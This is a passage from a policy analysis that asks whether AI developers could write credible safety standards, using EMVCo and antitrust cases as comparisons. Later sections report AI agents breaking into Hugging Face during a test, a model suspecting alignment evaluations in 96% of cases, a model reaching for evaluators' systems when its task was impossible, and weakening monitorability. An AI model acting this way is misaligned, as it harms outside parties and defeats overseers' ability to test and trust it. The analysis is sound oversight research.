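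Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, even though the volunteers had acted to benefit McDonnell & Miller and not ASME. The Court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent people from abusing its reputation.

An AI standards body would face the same danger whenever it interpreted its own rules. If a smaller developer asked whether its new safeguard met the standard, an employee of a larger competitor might help write the answer.

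### A vote packed with 230 people

The National Fire Protection Association publishes a code for electrical wiring, which many local governments adopt as law. In 1980, its members were to vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Almost all conduit was then steel. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) reproduces the Supreme Court's account of what happened.

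Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

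Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued and won a jury verdict. Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and companies are generally free to lobby governments even to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), and the verdict stood.

The association had opened its meeting to anyone who joined and paid, so the steel companies could win the vote by paying for people to attend. EMVCo's five-month waiting period and its power to choose its Advisors would make this harder, but that power also lets EMVCo's owners decide who votes on their work.

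Contreras reads the decision as prohibiting deliberate imbalance. In his view, the Court did not require standards bodies to give each interest group a fixed share of the votes, and a body does not break antitrust law merely because one group dominates it.

### Antivirus vendors and their testers

A dispute over antivirus software is the closest match to AI developers writing rules for how their own models are tested. In May 2018, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which had more software vendors than testing companies as members, adopted a standard for testing security products. The standard required testers to show vendors their test plans in advance.

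AMTSO argued that opaque or unfair tests cost vendors money they could spend on detecting threats. NSS Labs, which tested products without warning, believed that advance notice would let vendors tailor their products to the test and give customers a false sense of security. Both concerns are reasonable. A bad test can damage a good product's reputation, and TechTarget reported that NSS Labs later admitted its negative results for one CrowdStrike product were incomplete.

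In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott any tester that did not follow AMTSO's testing standard. AMTSO replied that the 2004 Act protected it from per se claims.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to accept this without evidence. AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers, so it might lack the balance that the Act requires. The department argued that the other attributes mean little without balance. For example, if a standard needs 70% of the vote and vendors hold 75 of 100 votes, they can approve it without any tester's support.

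In August 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed NSS Labs' claims but allowed the company to amend them. In its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, the court reasoned that the standard was voluntary and had a plausible benefit for competition. NSS Labs had also failed to show that AMTSO took part in a boycott, and ESET had voted against the standard. The court added that NSS Labs had not shown how much a boycott would matter, since Symantec and ESET could have been "1% or 100%" of its potential customers among vendors.

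The court said there might be factual questions about whether the 2004 Act applied, but it did not need to answer them. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint (MLex, *NSS Labs files amended lawsuit against Symantec, others*, 2019), then dropped the case that December without giving up its right to sue again (NSS Labs, 2019). The case therefore never established whether a body dominated by vendors can use the Act's protection.

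Baron and Larouche agreed with the Justice Department that a body must be balanced to qualify, but thought the department focused too narrowly on the number of members on each side. By May 2019, AMTSO's bylaws required separate majorities of testers and vendors to approve any testing standard. That would let testers block a standard even if vendors greatly outnumbered them, a power EMVCo does not give merchants.

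They also thought the court might have relied too much on the standard being voluntary, because companies can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid. EMVCo's owners did this when they made merchants without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud.

The dispute has a clear parallel in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still depend on tests run by the developers or by outside firms they select. If those developers also wrote the rules for testers, they could require advance notice of each test and train their models to pass it.

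### EMVCo's scorecard

The marks below are a judgement based on EMVCo's published rules and practice, and no official body has issued them.

| Criterion | Does EMVCo meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Partly | Anyone can comment on a late draft of a major specification, but early access costs money and only Advisors approved by the owners can vote |
| Balance | No | The six card networks hold every seat on the Board of Managers, and EMVCo reserves no Advisor seats for any group |
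| Due process | Partly | EMVCo publishes its rules, sets minimum comment periods and gives reasons for rejecting comments, but it judges objections to its own drafts |
| Appeals | No | The rules provide no appeal to anyone outside EMVCo |
| Consensus | Partly | Advisors vote on major specifications, but a revised draft can go forward without majority support, and the owners can override a rejection if they are unanimous |
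| No category above one-third | No | Card networks hold 12 of 12 seats on the Board of Managers |

EMVCo does best on due process, because it answers comments in writing, which many consortia do not do.

EMVCo could argue that the one-third criterion should apply to its Advisors, because they vote on specifications, but its rules would still allow terminal makers or any other group to fill more than a third of the Advisor seats. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that payment security is not "safety-related" in ANSI's sense, but the networks would still exceed the one-half limit that ANSI uses for other standards. If the networks kept their 12 seats, EMVCo would need at least 12 more members from other groups to meet the one-half limit and at least 24 more to meet the one-third limit.

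Baron and Larouche's distinction between dominance and balance helps explain why equal ownership does not solve this problem. Rules against dominance protect competitors from one another, while balance requirements protect groups on different sides of a market, such as the makers and users of a product. EMVCo's equal shares provide only the first kind of protection.

EMVCo's vote is also easier to win than the one in ANSI's example of consensus. Both require about half of the voters to take part, but EMVCo requires a simple majority of those voting yes or no, while ANSI's example requires two-thirds. If 45 Advisors voted yes or no, a proposal would need 23 votes in favour under EMVCo's rule and 30 under ANSI's example. ANSI allows developers to propose other methods, so this difference alone would not rule EMVCo out.

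### The consortia's reply

Consortia have long argued that these criteria suit older industries better than technology companies. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards organisations, most of them consortia, made this case to OMB when it was revising the circular. In *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* (2014), he says that companies began forming consortia in the early 1980s partly because traditional bodies were too slow. The technology might have changed by the time such a body had resolved every objection in writing.

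He sees a problem with each attribute. Consortia usually publish their standards for free and pay for their work with membership fees, so free participation could bankrupt them. Non-technical people would have little to contribute to their working groups and would rarely want to attend. Appeals would add weeks or months. Consensus is too vague a requirement, and it suggests near-unanimity, which consortia rarely need. He also doubts that members outside the United States would accept extra procedures to satisfy a US policy.

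OMB accepted some of this criticism. It dropped a requirement for opportunities to participate "at all stages" and replaced "full access" to other participants' views with "access". It also left agencies free to use other standards.

Contreras adds evidence that fixed shares of votes may achieve less than intended. ASTM International, a large standards organisation, balanced its voting committees, but smaller groups drawn mainly from industry did much of the detailed drafting. Consumer groups often lack the money or expertise to take part, and a small group with a guaranteed share may have more influence than it deserves. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, does not formally require balance, and anyone can take part without paying a membership fee. Contreras, who has served as its lawyer, considers the results effective and widely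 admired.

The argument for speed is strong in AI, because a test that takes three years to approve may be useless for the models that exist by then. But it does little to justify EMVCo's structure. EMVCo already answers comments in writing, and the US move to chip cards took more than a decade. Giving merchants board seats would not necessarily have delayed any specification by much. EMVCo also cannot claim the Internet Engineering Task Force's alternative to balance, because EMVCo charges for early access and chooses its voters.

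Updegrove concedes that ANSI's balance criteria "may make good sense in the context of safety and health standards". He objects mainly to applying them to standards that help products work together, where a bad choice is inconvenient and companies have good reason to fix it. A weak AI safety standard could hurt people who had no part in writing it, and the one-third criterion is meant for that situation.

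### What AI developers would risk

AI developers would not break US law merely by copying EMVCo's structure. But the resulting body would have a weak claim to the protection of the 2004 Act, because its owners would hold every board seat and outsiders would have no independent appeal. A company that sued it could argue for the per se rule and seek triple damages.

Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. The developers could probably offer a plausible reason for their standard, and the NSS Labs decision suggests that courts would then apply the rule of reason. The developers would face more legal risk if they used the standard to decide whom to work with. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic required evaluators to submit test plans in advance, and all denied access to a laboratory that refused. The laboratory could argue that it had lost most of the customers or models that matter in its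 market, which NSS Labs failed to show. It would still have to prove that the companies had agreed to shut it out.

The body would also have a weaker claim to government support. Agencies could use its standards while no voluntary consensus standard existed, giving it an early advantage. If a more open body later wrote a suitable alternative, federal policy would favour that alternative, and AI developers that sell to the government might have to meet both sets of standards.

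Better procedures would reduce these risks for the standards body more than for its owners. Even if the body met all five criteria and qualified under the 2004 Act, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face per se claims and triple damages over agreements they made within it.

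## The standards bodies that AI developers have built and proposed

The leading AI developers have run a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023, but nothing it publishes is binding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want a second body with a larger role, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have done so.

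### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these six as the current members. The Forum is a non-profit, so the members hold no shares in it, but they control it much as the card networks control EMVCo. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

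Each company in the Frontier Model Forum has one board member. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. EMVCo's chair at the end of 2025, by contrast, developed authentication products for Visa. The Forum's board members are less likely to be judging their own engineering, but several probably have to defend their employers' safety records to governments.

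The Forum's revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies had split the 2025 amount equally, each would have paid $500,000. Revenue of this size is enough to employ people who write guidance and organise meetings, but probably far too little for regular testing of frontier models, which needs a lot of computing power.

To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A start-up some months behind OpenAI and Google could therefore still qualify, as long as its model beat everything that was in wide use a year earlier.

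The company must also acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and disclose how it evaluates them. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports evaluations by third parties. It must commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

These entry criteria are the closest thing the Forum has to a binding rule, but they set no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them. They also exclude everyone who doesn't build or deploy frontier models. A retailer can pay to comment on EMVCo's early drafts, but a hospital, a consumer group or a testing laboratory has no equivalent way into the Forum. Outside experts take part when the Forum invites them, as it does for its regular meetings on biological risks.

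### What the Forum has published

Most of the Forum's publications are short briefs and longer technical reports on how to manage the most severe risks. They cover much of what an AI safety standard would need, including security practices, pre-release tests, capability thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments.

A brief from May 2025, for example, describes an emerging industry consensus on a biosafety threshold, the level of biological knowledge at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers. Developers would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. Keeping some results private is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. But developers would decide which results to keep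 private, so they could also hide embarrassing ones.

The Forum calls several of these documents "preliminary", and they mostly describe its members' practices and views rather than set requirements. A company could agree with everything in the brief on biosafety thresholds and still release a model that crosses one.

The Forum's founders and several philanthropists set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in 2023. The fund has supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research. Academic researchers and regulators can now use the test. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

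A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the fund. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, the Forum took over. A researcher who wants the fund's support to build a test that one of the developers might fail now has to apply to a body whose board includes that developer. The Forum may well support such work, but the fund has lost a useful separation from the developers.

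In March 2025, the Forum's members also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI finds a way around its own safeguards that might also work on Anthropic's models, it can warn Anthropic through the agreement. Developers outside the Forum have not signed, so they have no right to the same warning, although the Forum says it wants to work more with outsiders over time.

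### A public comment period on jailbreaks

Anyone can comment on the Forum's latest framework, which concerns jailbreaks, repeatable techniques for getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Ferreira (2026) reported on the framework on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* and compared it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rate software flaws.

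The framework rates jailbreaks that attackers could use for hacking. It combines scores for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. If one jailbreak gets a model to explain a well-known software flaw and another gets it to write working attacks on many kinds of system, the second would score higher on gain and scope. If the second also took only one copied sentence to use, it would score high on ease of deployment, and a developer with limited staff would know to fix it first.

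The Forum is accepting comments by email until 21 December 2026, about six weeks after Ferreira's article. That is longer than the month EMVCo guarantees the public. Unlike EMVCo, the Forum does not promise to answer each comment. It says it will review comments "in consultation with our members" and use the relevant ones in an updated version. It released version 1.0 before asking for comments, so developers can start using the framework while outsiders are still reviewing it.

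The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This matters because a developer may be tempted to rate a flaw in its own model as minor. But even a reliable rating would not oblige the developer to fix the flaw. The Forum's announcement quotes executives from five of the six members praising the framework, but nobody from Meta.

### Hassabis's proposal for a US-led body

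The Forum existed throughout the first half of 2026, but the US government directly decided whether a dangerous model could go on sale. In June, it used an export-control order to make Anthropic take its most advanced models offline, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted.

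Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). On 14 July, he proposed a permanent body to test frontier models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

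The new body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. Any model that met the thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter, and replace those that had become too easy.

A developer would then share a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

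At first, developers would take part voluntarily, so a company could release a model that had done badly on the tests or refuse to share it for testing. Hassabis wanted the United States to wait until the tests had proved reliable, then require frontier models to pass them before release on the US market. A failed test would then have much the same effect as the export-control order in June, but the developer would know the rules in advance.

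Hassabis also addressed the problem that divided antivirus companies and their testers. The body would initially develop its tests in consultation with the developers, so they could tailor their models to the tests. Later, it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the developers. It would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power to do this, and he expected the industry to provide most of the money.

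His essay is less definite about who would be in charge. It calls for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, so industry could still hold a majority. In the Axios interview, he said independent members should hold most of the seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. EMVCo has never had a comparable role. An agreement between competitors to delay their products would raise antitrust questions, which Hassabis does not discuss.

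### Who supported it

Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory leaders before publishing his plan. Within a week, he had the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box, two technology companies that do not lead in frontier AI, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also praised the plan.

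The developers still disagreed about the government's role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the positions three of their leaders took in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman proposed a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only Hassabis's plan was built around an industry-funded standards body.

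Policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but they find important gaps in the plans. They point out that developers currently give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis's proposal would not change this in its voluntary phase. They add that the body would soon hold secrets of a kind FINRA never has, because a finding that a model can break into a power grid would be valuable to a hostile government. Someone would have to decide what to classify before the first such finding arrived.

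### The administration's draft order

The administration was working on a similar plan. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The article, which Claims Journal republished, relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. They said that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it and that President Trump had not yet seen it.

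The proposal would have given both AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks had reason to want this, because a model that is good at hacking threatens them even if they never use it. Neither the Forum nor EMVCo gives that kind of role to companies that a weak standard would hurt. The sources did not explain how the regulator would raise money, which tests it would run or how far the SEC would supervise AI companies.

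Officials then drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August, as Hess (2026) also noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

Accounts of the reason differ. Stan wrote that the draft had failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 put more weight on opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both draw on The Information's reporting, and both could be true, because objections from powerful companies may have weakened support among officials.

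Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the week of 17 August, shortly before the reports that the order had stalled. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), he argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's preference for light regulation, but did not ask Trump to abandon the plan. That account comes from one unnamed White House official quoted by Business Insider.

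The plan had not been entirely abandoned in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Washington was still considering two models for a regulator, both of which industry would have run. Senior officials had also been meeting almost daily about possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). But Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

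### Three developers go ahead without the government

The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more, according to the unnamed sources behind 李's account. This gave the companies a reason to continue alone, and it means the government itself partly suggested a body without government oversight.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal. By then, the chief executive of the Canadian developer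 Cohere had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

Recent accidents added to the pressure. In one safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and code and was not running the test.

The Information reported the plan for SAFA on 24 September. OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were discussing a standards body, but the name, functions and candidates all come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

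### What SAFA would do

SAFA would have four main functions. The first is to support third-party testing of models before release. The second is to write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. These rules would require a developer whose agents broke into another company during a test to report it in the same form and by the same deadline as its competitors.

SAFA would also turn developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. For example, two developers might both have promised to test their models for biological risks, but one might spend a month on the tests and the other an afternoon. A standard could set the minimum tests, how long they should take, and which results call for more safeguards.

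Finally, SAFA would set qualifications for the independent auditors who examine models and laboratories, including those of the three companies that are creating it.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add further tests. The group had not agreed how the two bodies would divide the work.

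Membership was also open, though the sources did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. These companies could come under the standards later if their models met SAFA's benchmarks. Unless SAFA gives them a say before then, they would have to meet requirements that three competitors wrote, as JCB had to before it bought into EMVCo.

Nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. FINRA can discipline brokers, and the SEC supervises FINRA. SAFA would follow FINRA's model without that supervision, which would make it more like EMVCo. It would also lack the leverage that made EMVCo's specifications hard to avoid, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not run a network that their competitors need to reach customers.

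### The people considered for SAFA

The working group discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser:

| Candidate | Background | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | White House adviser on AI policy until June 2026, formerly a partner at the investment firm a16z | Leadership |
| Arati Prabhakar | Head of the White House science office under President Biden | Leadership |
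| Condoleezza Rice | Former US Secretary of State | Leadership |
| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist | Leadership |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Scientific adviser |
| Paul Christiano | Member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and adviser to CAISI | Scientific adviser |

According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not contacted some of the others on the list. Its sources could not say whether everyone on the list was still under consideration.

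The list suggests that the companies wanted people whom both political parties and safety researchers would take seriously. It is weaker evidence about SAFA's independence. Barnes and Christiano know how to evaluate models, but Christiano also sits on the board of a foundation tied to one of the three companies. It matters more whether a scientific adviser could block a weak standard or only advise against it, and the reports do not make this clear.

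One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern. SAFA's founders would presumably answer that SAFA would have more responsibilities than the Forum, which does not certify auditors or decide which models need assessment.

### Governments and international committees

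SAFA would join several other bodies that test AI models or write rules for them. CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK are government institutes that evaluate frontier models, and both have relied largely on developers' cooperation for access. Neither institute's findings can block a release on their own, although the export-control order against Anthropic showed that another part of the government may step in.

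On 22 September, two days before the first report about SAFA, 21 countries and the European Union also called for stronger international rules and oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, as Stan reported. Neither request had yet produced rules that a developer could test a model against.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee that writes detailed AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, which vote on drafts. An AI developer can send experts through its national body, but it has no vote of its own. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A developer could follow it well and still release a dangerous model, because the standard does not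 define which capabilities are too dangerous.

The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, at the request of the European Commission. National standards bodies hold the votes. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the part of the law it covers. The standards would remain voluntary, but regulators could penalise a company that broke the law itself. Most of this work concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, and has less to do with the dangers of frontier models.

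### Amodei's outline for legislation

In November 2026, while SAFA was still a plan, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a much larger role for government. He wanted a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

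Amodei's outline would cover earlier stages of development than SAFA's reported functions, which focus on testing before release. This matters if a model can do harm from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The two plans could work together, with SAFA writing the technical tests and a government agency requiring developers to pass them. Anthropic's participation in SAFA therefore does not mean it thinks an industry body is enough.

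The table compares these bodies and plans with EMVCo. "Not reported" means that the available accounts leave the point open.

| Body or plan | Who owns or runs it | Who can comment | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMVCo | Six card networks | Paying participants early, the public late | The owners, with a vote by Advisors on major specifications | The card networks, through their own rules |
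| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers fund it and fill its board | Experts it invites, and anyone on the jailbreak framework | The Forum, under its members' board | Nobody |
| Hassabis's proposal | A private body under federal oversight, with mostly industry money | Not specified | A board with an independent majority | Nobody at first, then the US through access to its market |
| The administration's plan | An independent regulator reporting to the SEC | Not reported, but AI and financial companies would help set standards | Not reported | Not reported |
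| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| US and UK institutes | The two governments | Varies by project | The institutes | Other parts of government, if they choose to act |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Experts and the public, through national bodies | National bodies, by vote | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
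| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies | Experts and the public, through national bodies | National bodies, by vote | Regulators, through the AI Act |
| Amodei's outline | Government | Anyone, by lobbying legislators | Legislators and the government | Government |

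## Whether AI developers could write credible safety standards

A body owned by AI developers would probably set stricter rules than its members would follow on their own, but it would have much less reason to make those rules strict enough to protect everyone else. Card networks face the same conflict of interest, but it has helped them that a card or terminal that departs from the common design stops working. AI developers would not have that help.

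### How strict would the standard be?

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration only, separates the problem of competition among developers from the problem of harm to outsiders.

A company chooses how strict to make its safety measures. A strictness of x costs the company x, and the expected harm from its models is 100/x, so doubling the strictness halves the expected harm. The best choice for society minimizes the total, x + 100/x. The minimum is at x = 10, where the measures cost 10 and the expected harm is also 10.

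Suppose the company bears only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. It then minimises x + 25/x and chooses a strictness of 5. The expected harm is now 20, and 15 of that falls on other people.

Competition makes this worse. A company that tests longer and refuses more requests will lose customers to laxer rivals, which is why an essay in Fortune (2026) calls unilateral restraint "a strategic liability". If the lost sales make strictness (x) four times as expensive, the company minimises 4x + 25/x and chooses a strictness of only 2.5.

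A common standard removes this penalty, because no company can win customers by being laxer than the others. The companies would then agree on 5.

| Situation | What each company minimises | Strictness | Expected harm | Safety costs plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone, bearing a quarter of the harm | 4x + 25/x | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 |
| Acting alone, bearing all the harm | 4x + 100/x | 5 | 20 | 25 |
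| Common standard, bearing a quarter of the harm | x + 25/x | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Common standard, bearing half the harm | x + 50/x | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Common standard, bearing all the harm | x + 100/x | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The last column leaves out lost sales, because one company's loss is its rivals' gain.

With these numbers, a consortium cuts the total from 42.5 to 25, most of the way to the lowest possible total of 20. This is a serious argument for letting developers coordinate. But the companies still choose 5, and dividing the votes differently among them would not change that, because none of them bears more than a quarter of the harm. Raising their share of the harm would lower the total to 20, but only if they also had a common standard. A company that bore all the harm and acted alone would still choose 5.

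The model assumes that every competitor joins. If enough stay out to double the members' cost of strictness, the members will choose a strictness of about 3.5. xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Lawfare article *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*.

### Who loses, and who would notice

Payments and AI differ in ways that affect both the strictness of a standard and anyone's ability to check it:

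| Question | Card payments | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | Banks, merchants and cardholders | Often people with no connection to the developer |
| Do products need a common design? | Yes, a card has to work in every terminal | No, an unsafe model still sells |
| Can a laboratory test conformity? | Yes, by comparing a product's responses with the specification | Only in part, because a model may recognise a test |
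| How fast do products change? | Slowly enough for approvals to last three or four years | A model can be out of date within months |
| Who holds the evidence? | Outsiders can buy the products and read the specifications | Mostly the developers |

Banks and merchants bear most of the cost of card fraud, and the card networks need their business. Merchants can count their losses and have complained about them for years. An AI accident can hurt people whose business the developer doesn't need, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

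The size of the loss also matters, because no company can pay for more harm than it is worth. A bank or a large shop can absorb a fraudulent $500 purchase, but if an accident caused $1 trillion of damage and the developer could pay at most $50 billion, it would bear a twentieth of the harm. In the model, companies that bear a twentieth agree on a common standard of about 2.2, which is laxer than the 2.5 a company chose on its own when it bore a quarter. For the worst accidents, a consortium could therefore remove all competitive pressure and still produce a very weak standard.

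Customers would not enforce an AI safety standard the way they enforce card standards when a card fails in a terminal. A model with poor safeguards works well for the person using it, and may sell better because it refuses fewer requests. AI developers also have no equivalent of the card industry's liability shift to use against one another.

EMVCo's near-universal adoption is limited evidence that AI developers could write credible safety standards, because much of its success came from getting products to work together, which an AI safety body would not need to do.

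### Models that may recognise a test

A payment terminal behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a shop, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found signs that AI models may not. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to misbehave.

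Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 of these tests and the model never misbehaves. If the tests are a fair sample of its normal behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 might show how it behaves when it doesn't. Based on those 40 alone, the true rate could be as high as 7% at the same confidence level.

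AISI's figure does not show whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test or for other reasons. A developer and an outside evaluator would see the same good results, and neither could easily tell which explanation was right.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions until it ended. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could eventually find it. An AI model might learn in training to detect safety tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no such code to find.

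Evaluators can try to catch misbehaviour by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, but this method is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties the method relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Models also cheat on tests of ability. AISI accidentally made one hacking test impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some.

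Some parts of an AI standard can still be tested. An auditor can check who has access to a model's weights or when a company reported an incident, and neither answer depends on how the model behaves. An industry body could probably write credible rules on these subjects fairly soon. The hardest rules to verify are those about whether a model is safe to release, which is the question outsiders care about most.

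### Tests that wear out

EMVCo can approve a terminal for several years because the terminal and the cards it reads change slowly. AI models change much faster, and the pace is rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

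If AI progress doubled in speed, models would gain four years of progress at the old pace during the two years it took to write a standard. The standard's tests might be too easy by then. Anthropic has already had this problem with its own tests of whether models can automate AI research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, the best of these tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well to be told apart by their results.

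Nguyen and colleagues add that a certificate means little if the system changes before the next measurement. They think the science of assessing frontier models is still unsettled. EMVCo could specify how a terminal should behave before anyone built one, but an AI standards body would have to keep revising its tests while researchers still argued about what those tests measured.

### Evidence that only the developer has

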